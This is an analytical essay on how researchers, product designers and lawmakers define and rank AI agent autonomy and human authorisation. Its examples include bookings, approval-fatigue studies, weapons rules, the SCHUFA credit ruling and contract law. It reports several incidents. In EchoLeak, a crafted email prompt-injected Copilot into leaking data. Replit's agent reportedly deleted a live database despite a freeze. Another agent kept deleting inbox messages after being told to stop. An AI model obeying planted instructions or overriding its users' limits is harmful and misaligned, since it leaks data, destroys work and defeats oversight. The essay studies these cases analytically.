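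By this test the program made none of the three bookings autonomously, and most products sold as autonomous agents would probably fail too. The definition leaves no intermediate levels to argue about, but it doesn't explain why A seems so different from C.

Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, object that Luck and d'Inverno leave out the user. They define four levels by when a system needs user input. They treat time as a series of steps:

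- At A0, the user gives input at every step.
- At A1, the user has to keep giving input, but with gaps.
- At A2, there is a point after which the system needs no more input.
- At A3, it needs none at all.

Level A1 includes both a system that needs input every second minute and one that needs it once every million minutes, or about every 1.9 years. To distinguish such systems, the scale includes a ratio, α, which is the number of steps without input divided by the total number of steps. The first system has an α of 0.5 and the second has an α of 0.999999.

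Even at A3, a person may supply the initial goal. If somebody tells a robot vacuum cleaner to keep the floor clean and it never needs help again, it is therefore fully autonomous by Kugele and colleagues' definition but only an ordinary agent by Luck and d'Inverno's. Kugele and colleagues concede that an alarm clock technically qualifies for one of their top two levels.

Counting messages also doesn't distinguish B from C. The woman sent one message each time, but "yes" accepted the agent's idea and "book the 9:40" expressed her own. Kugele and colleagues recognise that some messages carry more information than others, and leave that problem for later work.

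Under Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, either the person or the software can take the lead, and which one does is decided case by case. According to a summary by Cihon and colleagues, the system weighs the benefits and drawbacks of interrupting the user, the effort the interruption would demand, and the chance of getting a meaningful answer.

Some invented figures illustrate how much the time of day can matter. Suppose the agent estimates a 90% chance that the woman wants the $240 flight. A flight she wants is worth $300 to her on top of the fare, and one she doesn't want wastes the $240. Buying without asking is worth $246 on average (0.9 × $300 − 0.1 × $240).

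Asking first would prevent an unwanted purchase, but the flight will sell out if she doesn't reply. At 2 a.m. the chance of a reply might be 20%, and waking her might be as bad as losing $20, so asking is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 300 − 20 = $34. At noon the chance of a reply is 95% and interrupting her is only as bad as losing $2, so asking is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 300 − 2 = $254.50. It is better for the agent to buy without asking at 2 a.m. and to ask first at noon, even though its abilities and her wishes are the same at both times.

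This calculation doesn't show that the agent is allowed to buy anything, because the result would be the same if she had never let the agent spend money.

### Kinds of authorisation

A person can authorise an action before the agent begins or while it is working. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Some set limits in advance, some followed the agent's work as it happened, and some reviewed the result. A review afterwards is permission only in a loose sense, because it may come too late to undo the action. The woman can still cancel the 2 a.m. ticket in the morning if it is refundable, but not otherwise.

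Authorisation also varies in scope. She can approve one purchase, or a whole class of purchases, as she did with her $300 limit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which classifies the approval requests in existing tools, includes several scopes in between. The coding agent Devin asks its user to approve a plan, and later the finished changes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a sealed-off area and asks before acting outside it. Some tools also let the user edit a proposed action before approving it, so the user helps choose the step.

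A single job can mix these. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which coding agents help scientists run computing jobs. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. It needs confirmation to submit a job or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. The designers restricted writing elsewhere because an agent with free access to the whole directory could change the file that contains its own permissions.

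How permission is given also matters, because people often don't answer requests for it. In AutoGen, the toolkit that Cihon and colleagues examined, an agent with an automatic reply may continue after a delay if nobody answers its request for input.

If the agent continues without a reply, the user may have read the request and been satisfied with it. She may also have still been reading when the time ran out, or been at lunch. In the first case she had a veto and chose not to use it. In the other two she decided nothing, but a log of the exchange could look the same in all three.

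Cihon and colleagues give their lowest autonomy rating for human involvement to agents that always consult the user, and their highest to agents that never do. An AutoGen agent with an automatic reply can switch from the first behaviour to the second just because the user has left her desk. Cihon and colleagues also describe arrangements in which one agent talks to the user while running other agents that never consult anybody, so most of the work happens without the user's involvement.

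A user can explicitly approve an action without understanding what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request for approval to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code is in the script. The study covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both.

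### Initiation and authorisation together

The table below combines the trigger with the kind of permission. It has eight cells, and the three bookings fill only three of them.

| | Standing permission | Approval of this action | A notice that nobody answers | No permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The person raises the matter** | She types "get me to Boston by noon", and the agent buys a $240 ticket without asking | **C.** She types "book the 9:40" | She asks for a flight, and the agent announces that it will buy one in ten minutes | She asks for a flight, and the agent adds a hotel |
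| **The agent raises the matter** | **A.** It buys a $240 replacement at 2 a.m. | **B.** It proposes a $420 replacement, and she taps "approve" | It finds a replacement and announces that it will buy it in ten minutes | It buys the $420 replacement without asking |

In C, her command is also her approval, because she named the flight.

A and B are each system-initiated and human-authorised. An action can be both because "system-initiated" means that the system started it, rather than a person or some other party, while "human-authorised" means that a person permitted it.

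This is a problem for any scale that runs from "a person authorises" at one end to "the system initiates" at the other. C belongs near the human end, since the woman raised the matter and chose the purchase. A belongs further along, since she did neither that night. B and the Boston booking both fall between them, but it is unclear in what order, because in B the agent took the initiative and she kept the final decision, while for Boston she took the initiative and left the final decision to the agent.

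Neither booking is more autonomous in both respects, and Shajari's partial order allows such pairs to go unranked. On a single scale, one must rank higher or the two must be equal. The Boston booking ranks higher on Sheridan and Verplank's levels because the agent bought the ticket without approval. A designer who cared mainly about software that raises matters unprompted would rank B higher. The two designers already agree on the facts of the bookings, so more facts would not settle which ranks higher.

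### Three incidents and the rules behind their labels

*The Agent Incident Registry* uses four labels for autonomy: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. Its curators explain their reasoning for three borderline cases, and each explanation implies a rule.

The case they label "assistant" is EchoLeak. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, leak private data. The user didn't have to click on the email, because Copilot retrieved it automatically while handling a request from the user. The attacker supplied the instruction, and nobody authorised the leak. The curators chose the lowest label because the user had started the interaction and Copilot "did not own an ongoing task". Their rule seems to be that a system without a continuing task of its own is an assistant,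 even if it does something the user neither asked for nor approved.

They label the Replit case "semi-autonomous". In July 2025 Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, after repeated instructions not to change anything. It ranks above a copilot because it issued commands without approval, but below full autonomy because its user had delegated the task. Under this rule, delegating a task counts as partly authorising everything the agent does while carrying it out. An agent that follows its instructions and one that violates them can therefore get the same label. That is defensible for a measure of independence, but "semi-autonomous" doesn't imply that the user had partly permitted the deletion.

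The "fully autonomous" example is Remoteli, a bot that ran continuously, monitoring incoming text and publishing posts that no person checked first. Presumably, whoever set it up had given it standing permission to post. This implies that a system given permission at set-up can still count as fully autonomous if it keeps running and nobody approves its actions as they happen.

The rules for Replit and Remoteli can conflict. Like the Remoteli bot, the woman's travel agent runs continuously, and it bought the 2 a.m. ticket with no one checking, much as the bot published its posts. But it was also doing a job its user had delegated to it, as Replit's agent was. A coder would have to decide whether her instruction in March was more like handing over a programming task or switching on a bot.

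The EchoLeak label also depends on the curators asking who started the action before asking who authorised it. If they had started with authorisation, they could hardly have given EchoLeak the lowest autonomy label, since no one approved the data transfer. The registry has a separate field for who acted, in which a system that fetches something from the internet by itself counts as having acted if no human choice intervened. An incident can therefore count as the agent's own action and still get the lowest autonomy label.

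### Whether approvals are real decisions

All of this assumes that a person who approves an action has made a decision about it. A fair amount of evidence now bears on that assumption, most of it from programmers, and much of it casts doubt on it.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

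The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also comparing them with an automatic check it wanted customers to adopt, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a result this low is hard to attribute entirely to the setting, and people getting tired of the requests would explain the decline over a session.

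Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions closely before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. About 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, and the difference from other developers was not statistically significant.

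Approving a command differs from reviewing code because the approver has to predict what the command will do, often in the middle of other work, while a reviewer can reread finished code. The command's effects may never appear in the code.

Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated by checking requests more closely. They found the reverse for 48 of 77 combinations of work and action type, where developers who allowed more autonomy more often approved requests without close review. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also see more requests, but the association remained after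 Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

The developers reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be sensible. But in this sample, the developers who delegated the most were often the ones who paid the least attention to requests for approval.

Ordinary users face choices closer to the woman's. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks participants were supervising and seven went beyond them.

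One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven unrequested actions. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. The table shows the share of approval requests that people granted for four of the unrequested actions. For the third group, it covers only people whose rule was "ask".

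| Unrequested action | Approved every action | Model screened first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The group with its own rules blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than the group that had to approve every action, by about 20 percentage points. This is partly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask", which postponed the decision. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

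The study was a simulation in which participants had nothing real to lose, and Yan later recruited more people into the rules group without random assignment. The study is most useful here for separating what the task requires from what the user is willing to permit. The lounge pass was not part of the task, so the assistant initiated it, but most people in the rules group who saw the request authorised it. A coder who looked only at the approvals would record a day of closely supervised errands, while one who looked at what people had asked for would record an assistant that kept adding tasks.

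Some approvals leave the person little to decide, because the system has already narrowed the options. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with a shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a purchasing director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each makes the final choice, but only after the software has selected the evidence, put one option first and left others out. Disagreeing with the software also takes extra work. Bader wants companies to record what the system ranked and filtered, as well as who approved the decision.

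His article is an opinion piece with no measurements of how often this happens, but booking B shows how it can. The agent showed the woman one flight, at $420, and she could choose only whether to buy that ticket. If there was a $310 flight two hours later, the agent had in effect rejected it for her.

People can exercise more judgement when approving an agent's actions if they have something to disagree with. Claude Code users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the plans it presents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes to a file) were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Users may reject more plans because plans are wrong more often than commands are dangerous. But a plan also shows the user what the agent is trying to achieve,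 which a line of code may not.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the woman can only answer "no" to the $420 flight, the agent can't tell whether she wants a cheaper flight, a train or to stay at home. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what someone wants, since the person may only be tired of the question. An agent that learned to stop asking because its user always tapped "yes" would then be acting on a standing permission she never meant to give.

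### Standing permission as control

If approvals are often this careless, it seems odd to treat them as the best evidence that a person is in charge. The woman set her $300 limit in March, when she had time to think about what she could afford and how much she disliked missing meetings. Her tap to approve the $420 flight may have taken two seconds. There is a good case that she had more control over the purchase made while she slept than over the flight she approved.

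People already regard some automatic actions as their own because they authorised them in advance. Someone who sets up a monthly bank transfer for the rent would say they pay their rent, though they do nothing on the day. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as the developer's deliberate choice, and a user's decision to let an agent proceed without asking can be just as deliberate.

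Anthropic makes a similar argument based on its finding that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted more often. It concludes that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Any legal test of human involvement also has to account for the possibility that approving every action doesn't improve safety.

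The interruptions are only indirect evidence of good supervision. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these users were clearly paying attention to the work, but they might not have caught a dangerous command that ran in half a second.

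The agent can also return a decision to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops Anthropic analysed, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. The agent then raises the decision and the person makes it, which is the reverse of a command like "book the 9:40". Anthropic doesn't claim that the agent always stops at the right moments.

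Yan's figures give some unexpected support to deciding in advance. Rules that participants had set beforehand, either "allow" or "never", blocked 31 of 46 unrequested actions (67%). When participants had chosen "ask", they refused only 66 of 199 (33%). The comparison isn't a fair test, because people who choose "never" are probably more cautious already, and participants used "never" mostly for private information. But the result fits the idea that people can judge a kind of action more firmly than a single polite request.

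A standing permission can also be given with as little thought as a careless tap. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Some 5% of users allowed any command. Another 43% had rules that allowed, for example, anything run through the programming language Python, which is almost as broad in practice, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Some of these users surely knew what they were permitting, but others probably just wanted the requests about Python to stop.

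The limit must also be one that the agent can't ignore. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. She had reserved the decision for herself only through an instruction, which the agent could disregard, unlike a spending limit that the payment system enforces.

The case for counting the $240 booking as the woman's decision is strongest if she understood what she was allowing, the $300 limit was enforced, and she could withdraw her permission. It also helps if she finds out what the agent has done. Developers seem to want similar things. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, they mentioned reliability in two thirds of the 175 usable answers, and in 59% they asked for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or undo.

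Even a well-designed standing permission leaves some decisions to the agent. In March the woman could not have known which airline would cancel, or that the replacement flight would have a four-hour stop in Denver. She authorised a type of purchase, and the agent chose the specific flight. It is fair to call the booking hers when asking who is answerable for the $240, but less fair when asking why the trip includes a stop in Denver, because the agent made that choice.

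### Leaving the permission to software

Claude Code's newer "auto mode" is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that in this mode Claude "makes permission decisions on your behalf". Before each action runs, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones) checks whether it is destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. If the classifier refuses an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval.

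If authorisation means a person's permission, the classifier can't authorise anything. The user has given standing permission for whatever the classifier lets through. Anyone can check that $240 is within the $300 limit, but whether a command is "destructive" is a judgement that a model makes afresh each time, so the user can't list in advance what they have allowed.

The classifier may well make better judgements than a tired person, as it did in the test with the paid testers. That is a reason to use it, but it doesn't change who made the decision. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

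In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, where Claude Code had previously asked about each action. Users who had chosen another default kept it, and the rest were due to get a notice in the product. A user who reads the notice and leaves the setting alone could have vetoed the change but didn't, while one who dismisses it unread is in the same position as the AutoGen user who was at lunch.

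## Where laws and official guidance draw the line

Lawmakers and officials in several fields have had to choose a boundary between a person's act and a machine's, and they have chosen different ones. If the woman refuses to pay for the 2 a.m. ticket, a judge has to decide whether she or her travel agent program bought it, a question a researcher can leave open. An official faces a similar question when deciding whether a new weapon needs special approval.

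### Weapons: who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, and time the shot. If it spots a tank that nobody was looking for and proposes an attack, the weapon is still semi-autonomous as long as the operator chooses the target. This is like the $420 flight in the travel example, which the woman approved with a tap.

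The operator may also select a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. The woman's $300 limit covered a class of purchases, so a weapon acting on that kind of standing permission would be autonomous.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the definitions don't settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected.

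Another hard case is a weapon that could act alone but doesn't. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Under the directive's wording, such a weapon could count as either autonomous or semi-autonomous, because the first term depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what its designers intend. The approval rules are clearer, because a semi-autonomous weapon avoids the special review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.

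Under that review, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a staffed base against sudden attacks and fire only at objects. The exemption seems to cover the C-RAM gun, if half a second is enough time for its operator to intervene. The C-RAM would then count as autonomous but need no more review by senior officials than a semi-autonomous weapon does.

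The directive requires designers to make sure that a weapon's operators and their commanders can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the department never specified what level is appropriate or who decides. American diplomats had defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. Their point is fair, since missile defence and infantry combat leave very different amounts of time to think, but the vagueness makes the standard hard for an outsider to check.

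The directive also covers less than its title suggests, because it excludes mines and all "cyberspace capabilities". It would not apply to a software agent that broke into an enemy's network, even if no one supervised the agent.

These definitions date from January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards (DefenseScoop, 2026).

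### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a shorter definition. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The ICRC is concerned that the people who use such a weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

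In its 2021 position, the ICRC described autonomous weapons as ones that a person activates but that later trigger their own strikes, when their sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. Landmines work this way, and the ICRC has called them rudimentary autonomous weapons. A mine makes no plans and has almost no abilities, so it would be at or near the bottom of any scale based on capability.

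Governments have been discussing a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts argued for years over the wording. In 2025 the chair proposed a definition covering systems that can "select and engage a target" without intervention by a human user. Some delegations insisted on adding "identify", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair then restored "identify" and replaced "user" with "operator".

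Because "and" joins the extra verb to the others, a government could argue that its weapon was outside the definition if a person had identified the targets, even if the machine then chose which to hit. The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* limits this argument with a new subparagraph, under which a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

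At the group's last session in 2026, the chair explained that a system still meets the definition if a person sets a category of targets and the system determines which objects in it to identify, select and engage, according to a United Nations transcript. This is close to the American rule that a general class of targets is not a specific group. In August the ICRC (2026) called the definition then under discussion "workable and principled" and urged governments not to weaken it. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript.

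Governments disagreed much more about what should follow from the definition. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most of them wanted to begin negotiating a binding treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of the proposal changed on the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

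The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should bind them. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

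The parties also use different terms for sufficient human involvement. The ICRC wants "meaningful human control", the UN draft referred in early 2026 to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The American phrase is the easiest to satisfy without controlling the weapon after launch, because an officer can exercise judgement beforehand.

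These definitions all concern weapons, but software in an office can also choose targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials should treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under the 2023 directive, a system that points out targets to an operator can still count as semi-autonomous. But if the operator nearly always accepts the software's choice, their role may be mostly a formality.

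### Decisions about people: whether the human review is real

European judges have faced a similar problem with credit scores. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

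Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision is still "solely" automated if a company pays an employee just to click "confirm" on every result. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice considered the hard case in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the result to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

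The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank might not know.

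The line drawn in the SCHUFA case is very different from the one on most autonomy scales. A computer that recommends an option and leaves the action to someone else is in the lower half of Sheridan and Verplank's levels. In SCHUFA, the final human choice did not matter much because the score had largely determined the result. A bank that weighed the score against the applicant's income and employment history could better argue that its staff made the decision, but the judges gave no percentage at which reliance on the score becomes strong.

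A high rate of agreement isn't enough to settle this, just as it wasn't for Claude Code's permission requests. Someone would also need to know what information the bank's employee saw, how long they had, and what happened when they disagreed.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations that specify whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases.

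The British test is close to the European one, but the result matters less because companies in the UK may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, such as telling people about the decision and letting them contest it before a human. The strictest limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In the EU, significant automated decisions still need to fall under one of the exceptions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state more directly when these decisions are allowed.

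The right to contest a decision brings in a human reviewer at a later stage. A loan applicant has no veto beforehand, and the review may begin only after the bank has refused the loan. An engineer would still classify the original decision as fully automated.

### Contracts: whether anyone has to be watching

The rules on electronic contracts were written to address nearly the opposite worry, that a buyer or seller could get out of a deal because no human had been involved in making it.

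The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently "to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without "review or action by an individual". Either initiating or responding is enough, so a program can qualify even if it only responds.

The difficult case is when two programs agree on a sale while their owners are asleep. Under the Act, the programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent in the older legal sense of a person who acts for another.

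The E-Sign Act, a federal law from 2000, adds that an electronic agent acts without human review or action "at the time of the action or response". A program acting on a standing permission can therefore qualify. The woman gave her instruction in March, but her program is still an electronic agent in June because nobody reviewed the purchase when the program made it. She probably still has to pay, because the Act protects contracts made by electronic agents if their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound, and she set the program up to buy tickets for her.

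If the program had bought the $420 ticket without asking, it would have broken her limit. The American definitions offer little guidance on that, but the 2024 model law on automated contracting from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) covers unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An optional article lets that person avoid the consequences if they could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew or should have known that.

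The woman would probably lose under that article. Even if she could not have expected her program to ignore the limit, an airline selling an ordinary $420 ticket has no reason to suspect anything is wrong. She would have a better case if the program had bought forty seats on the same flight in her name. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, so for now the article is mostly a proposal that legislators can adopt.

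These rules allow a contract to be made without human involvement at the time, as long as a court can attribute the result to a person or company. The line they draw is therefore of little use for describing how closely someone supervises an agent, which it was never meant to do.

### Medicine: whether the doctor has to act or object

The American Medical Association maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing. Its taxonomy for AI, which took effect in 2022, has three categories. Assistive software detects relevant data, augmentative software analyses or measures it, and autonomous software interprets it and reaches a clinical conclusion without a physician being involved at the time. The association divides the autonomous category into three levels.

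| Level | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Draws a conclusion and offers options for diagnosis or treatment | Can contest the conclusion, and must act to carry out an option |
| II | Draws a conclusion and initiates diagnosis or treatment, with an alert and a chance to override | May need to act to carry it out |
| III | Draws a conclusion and initiates treatment | Must take the initiative to contest it |

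The difference between levels I and III resembles the difference between approval and veto. If the physician does nothing, the treatment goes ahead at level III but not at level I.

Medical software can be called autonomous even if it does nothing to the patient. Some clinics use a program that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. A member of staff takes the photograph, and the program reports a result with no eye specialist involved. The billing code describes this analysis as autonomous. On Zhao and colleagues' scale for online services, a system that only scores data supplied by a person would be at level 0.

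The billing rule makes sense for deciding what to pay for, because an insurer pays for a specialist's work only if a specialist, rather than the program, has read the image. Whether the program can also book the patient's next appointment is irrelevant to that payment.

### Official texts on AI systems and agents

General laws on AI mostly don't specify a level of autonomy. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", among other conditions. The phrase follows the OECD's definition, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same words in its 2023 framework for managing AI risks. None of the three attaches numbers to the levels.

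The AI Act, as quoted by Cihon and colleagues, defines autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission explained that even a program that does nothing until a person types something in can qualify if it generates its output by itself. The autonomy condition excludes only systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement, so a chatbot and an agent that runs unsupervised for a week both meet it.

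The threshold is low because it helps determine which systems the Act covers at all. The heavier duties depend mainly on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output and to stop the system, and must be aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

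That last rule is unusually specific about approval. It requires a set number of people to check separately before the action. Even so, the law can't guarantee that they look carefully, and two tired people can both confirm a bad match. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems.

In explaining its definition, the OECD adds that a system acts independently after humans delegate autonomy to it, so a standing permission doesn't make the system less autonomous. In its 2026 work on agentic AI, the OECD reviewed how existing definitions use terms like "agent" and "agentic" but did not set a legal threshold for either.

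Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI focuses on practical measures, such as limits on tools and approval checkpoints. The government suggests placing the checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible steps. It also warns that people may trust an agent too much because it has worked well before. The framework is voluntary and doesn't classify agents as autonomous or not, so an organisation can follow it without deciding whether its agent is at level 3 or level 4.

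Whether an agent would count as fully autonomous under NIST's 2005 definition depends heavily on the scope of its mission. An agent that can only sort one inbox might qualify more easily than one that runs half a company but asks a question once a day.

### Tying liability to levels

*Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 proposal by Smakman and co-authors, sets out a preliminary taxonomy of autonomy to help structure decisions about who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. It takes self-driving cars as its model and uses the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a case study.

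Under that Act, a car travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This definition is close to the boundary between SAE levels 2 and 3. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. They become responsible again if the car signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out.

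The idea has some appeal for agents. If a company sells an agent as needing no supervision, it seems unfair to blame the user for not supervising it. But if the company says the user must approve every payment, and the user turns off approvals, the user should probably bear more of the loss.

But the British scheme depends on more than a level of autonomy. A public authority approves the feature, a named company takes responsibility for it, and the car clearly signals when the person must take over. Most software agents have none of these. For example, the incident registry's label of "semi-autonomous" doesn't determine who should pay for the database that Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted. A court would also want to know what Replit had promised, what the user had allowed, and whether either could have prevented the deletion.

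A level might still be useful as a presumption that either side could rebut. It would have to describe the agent's settings at the time of the harm, since the same product can run with or without approvals.

### Different purposes and real mistakes

Most of the differences between these rules follow from their purposes. For example, a contract lawyer would hold the woman to the 2 a.m. ticket because the airline needs to know that it has sold a seat. Someone applying the weapons definition by analogy would say that the program selected the flight, because she had approved only a class of flights in advance. These answers are compatible because she can owe the airline $240 even if the program chose the flight.

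The same reasoning explains why the SCHUFA judges discounted a human decision that the Pentagon might accept. Article 22 protects the person whom the decision affects, and that person gains nothing from a bank employee who only passes on a score. Officials use the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mainly to decide which weapons need extra review before the military builds and fields them, so the definition depends on the weapon's design and intended use. At that stage, they can't know how carefully each operator will look at the screen.

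Different purposes don't explain every problem with these definitions. The Pentagon's definition doesn't say whether a scattered formation is still a specific target group, a gap the Pentagon could fix. Another gap is the mismatch between what a weapon "can" do and what its designers intend. EU and UK law have the same purpose, to protect people from unfair automated decisions, but they differ because the British government deliberately chose to permit more automated decisions.

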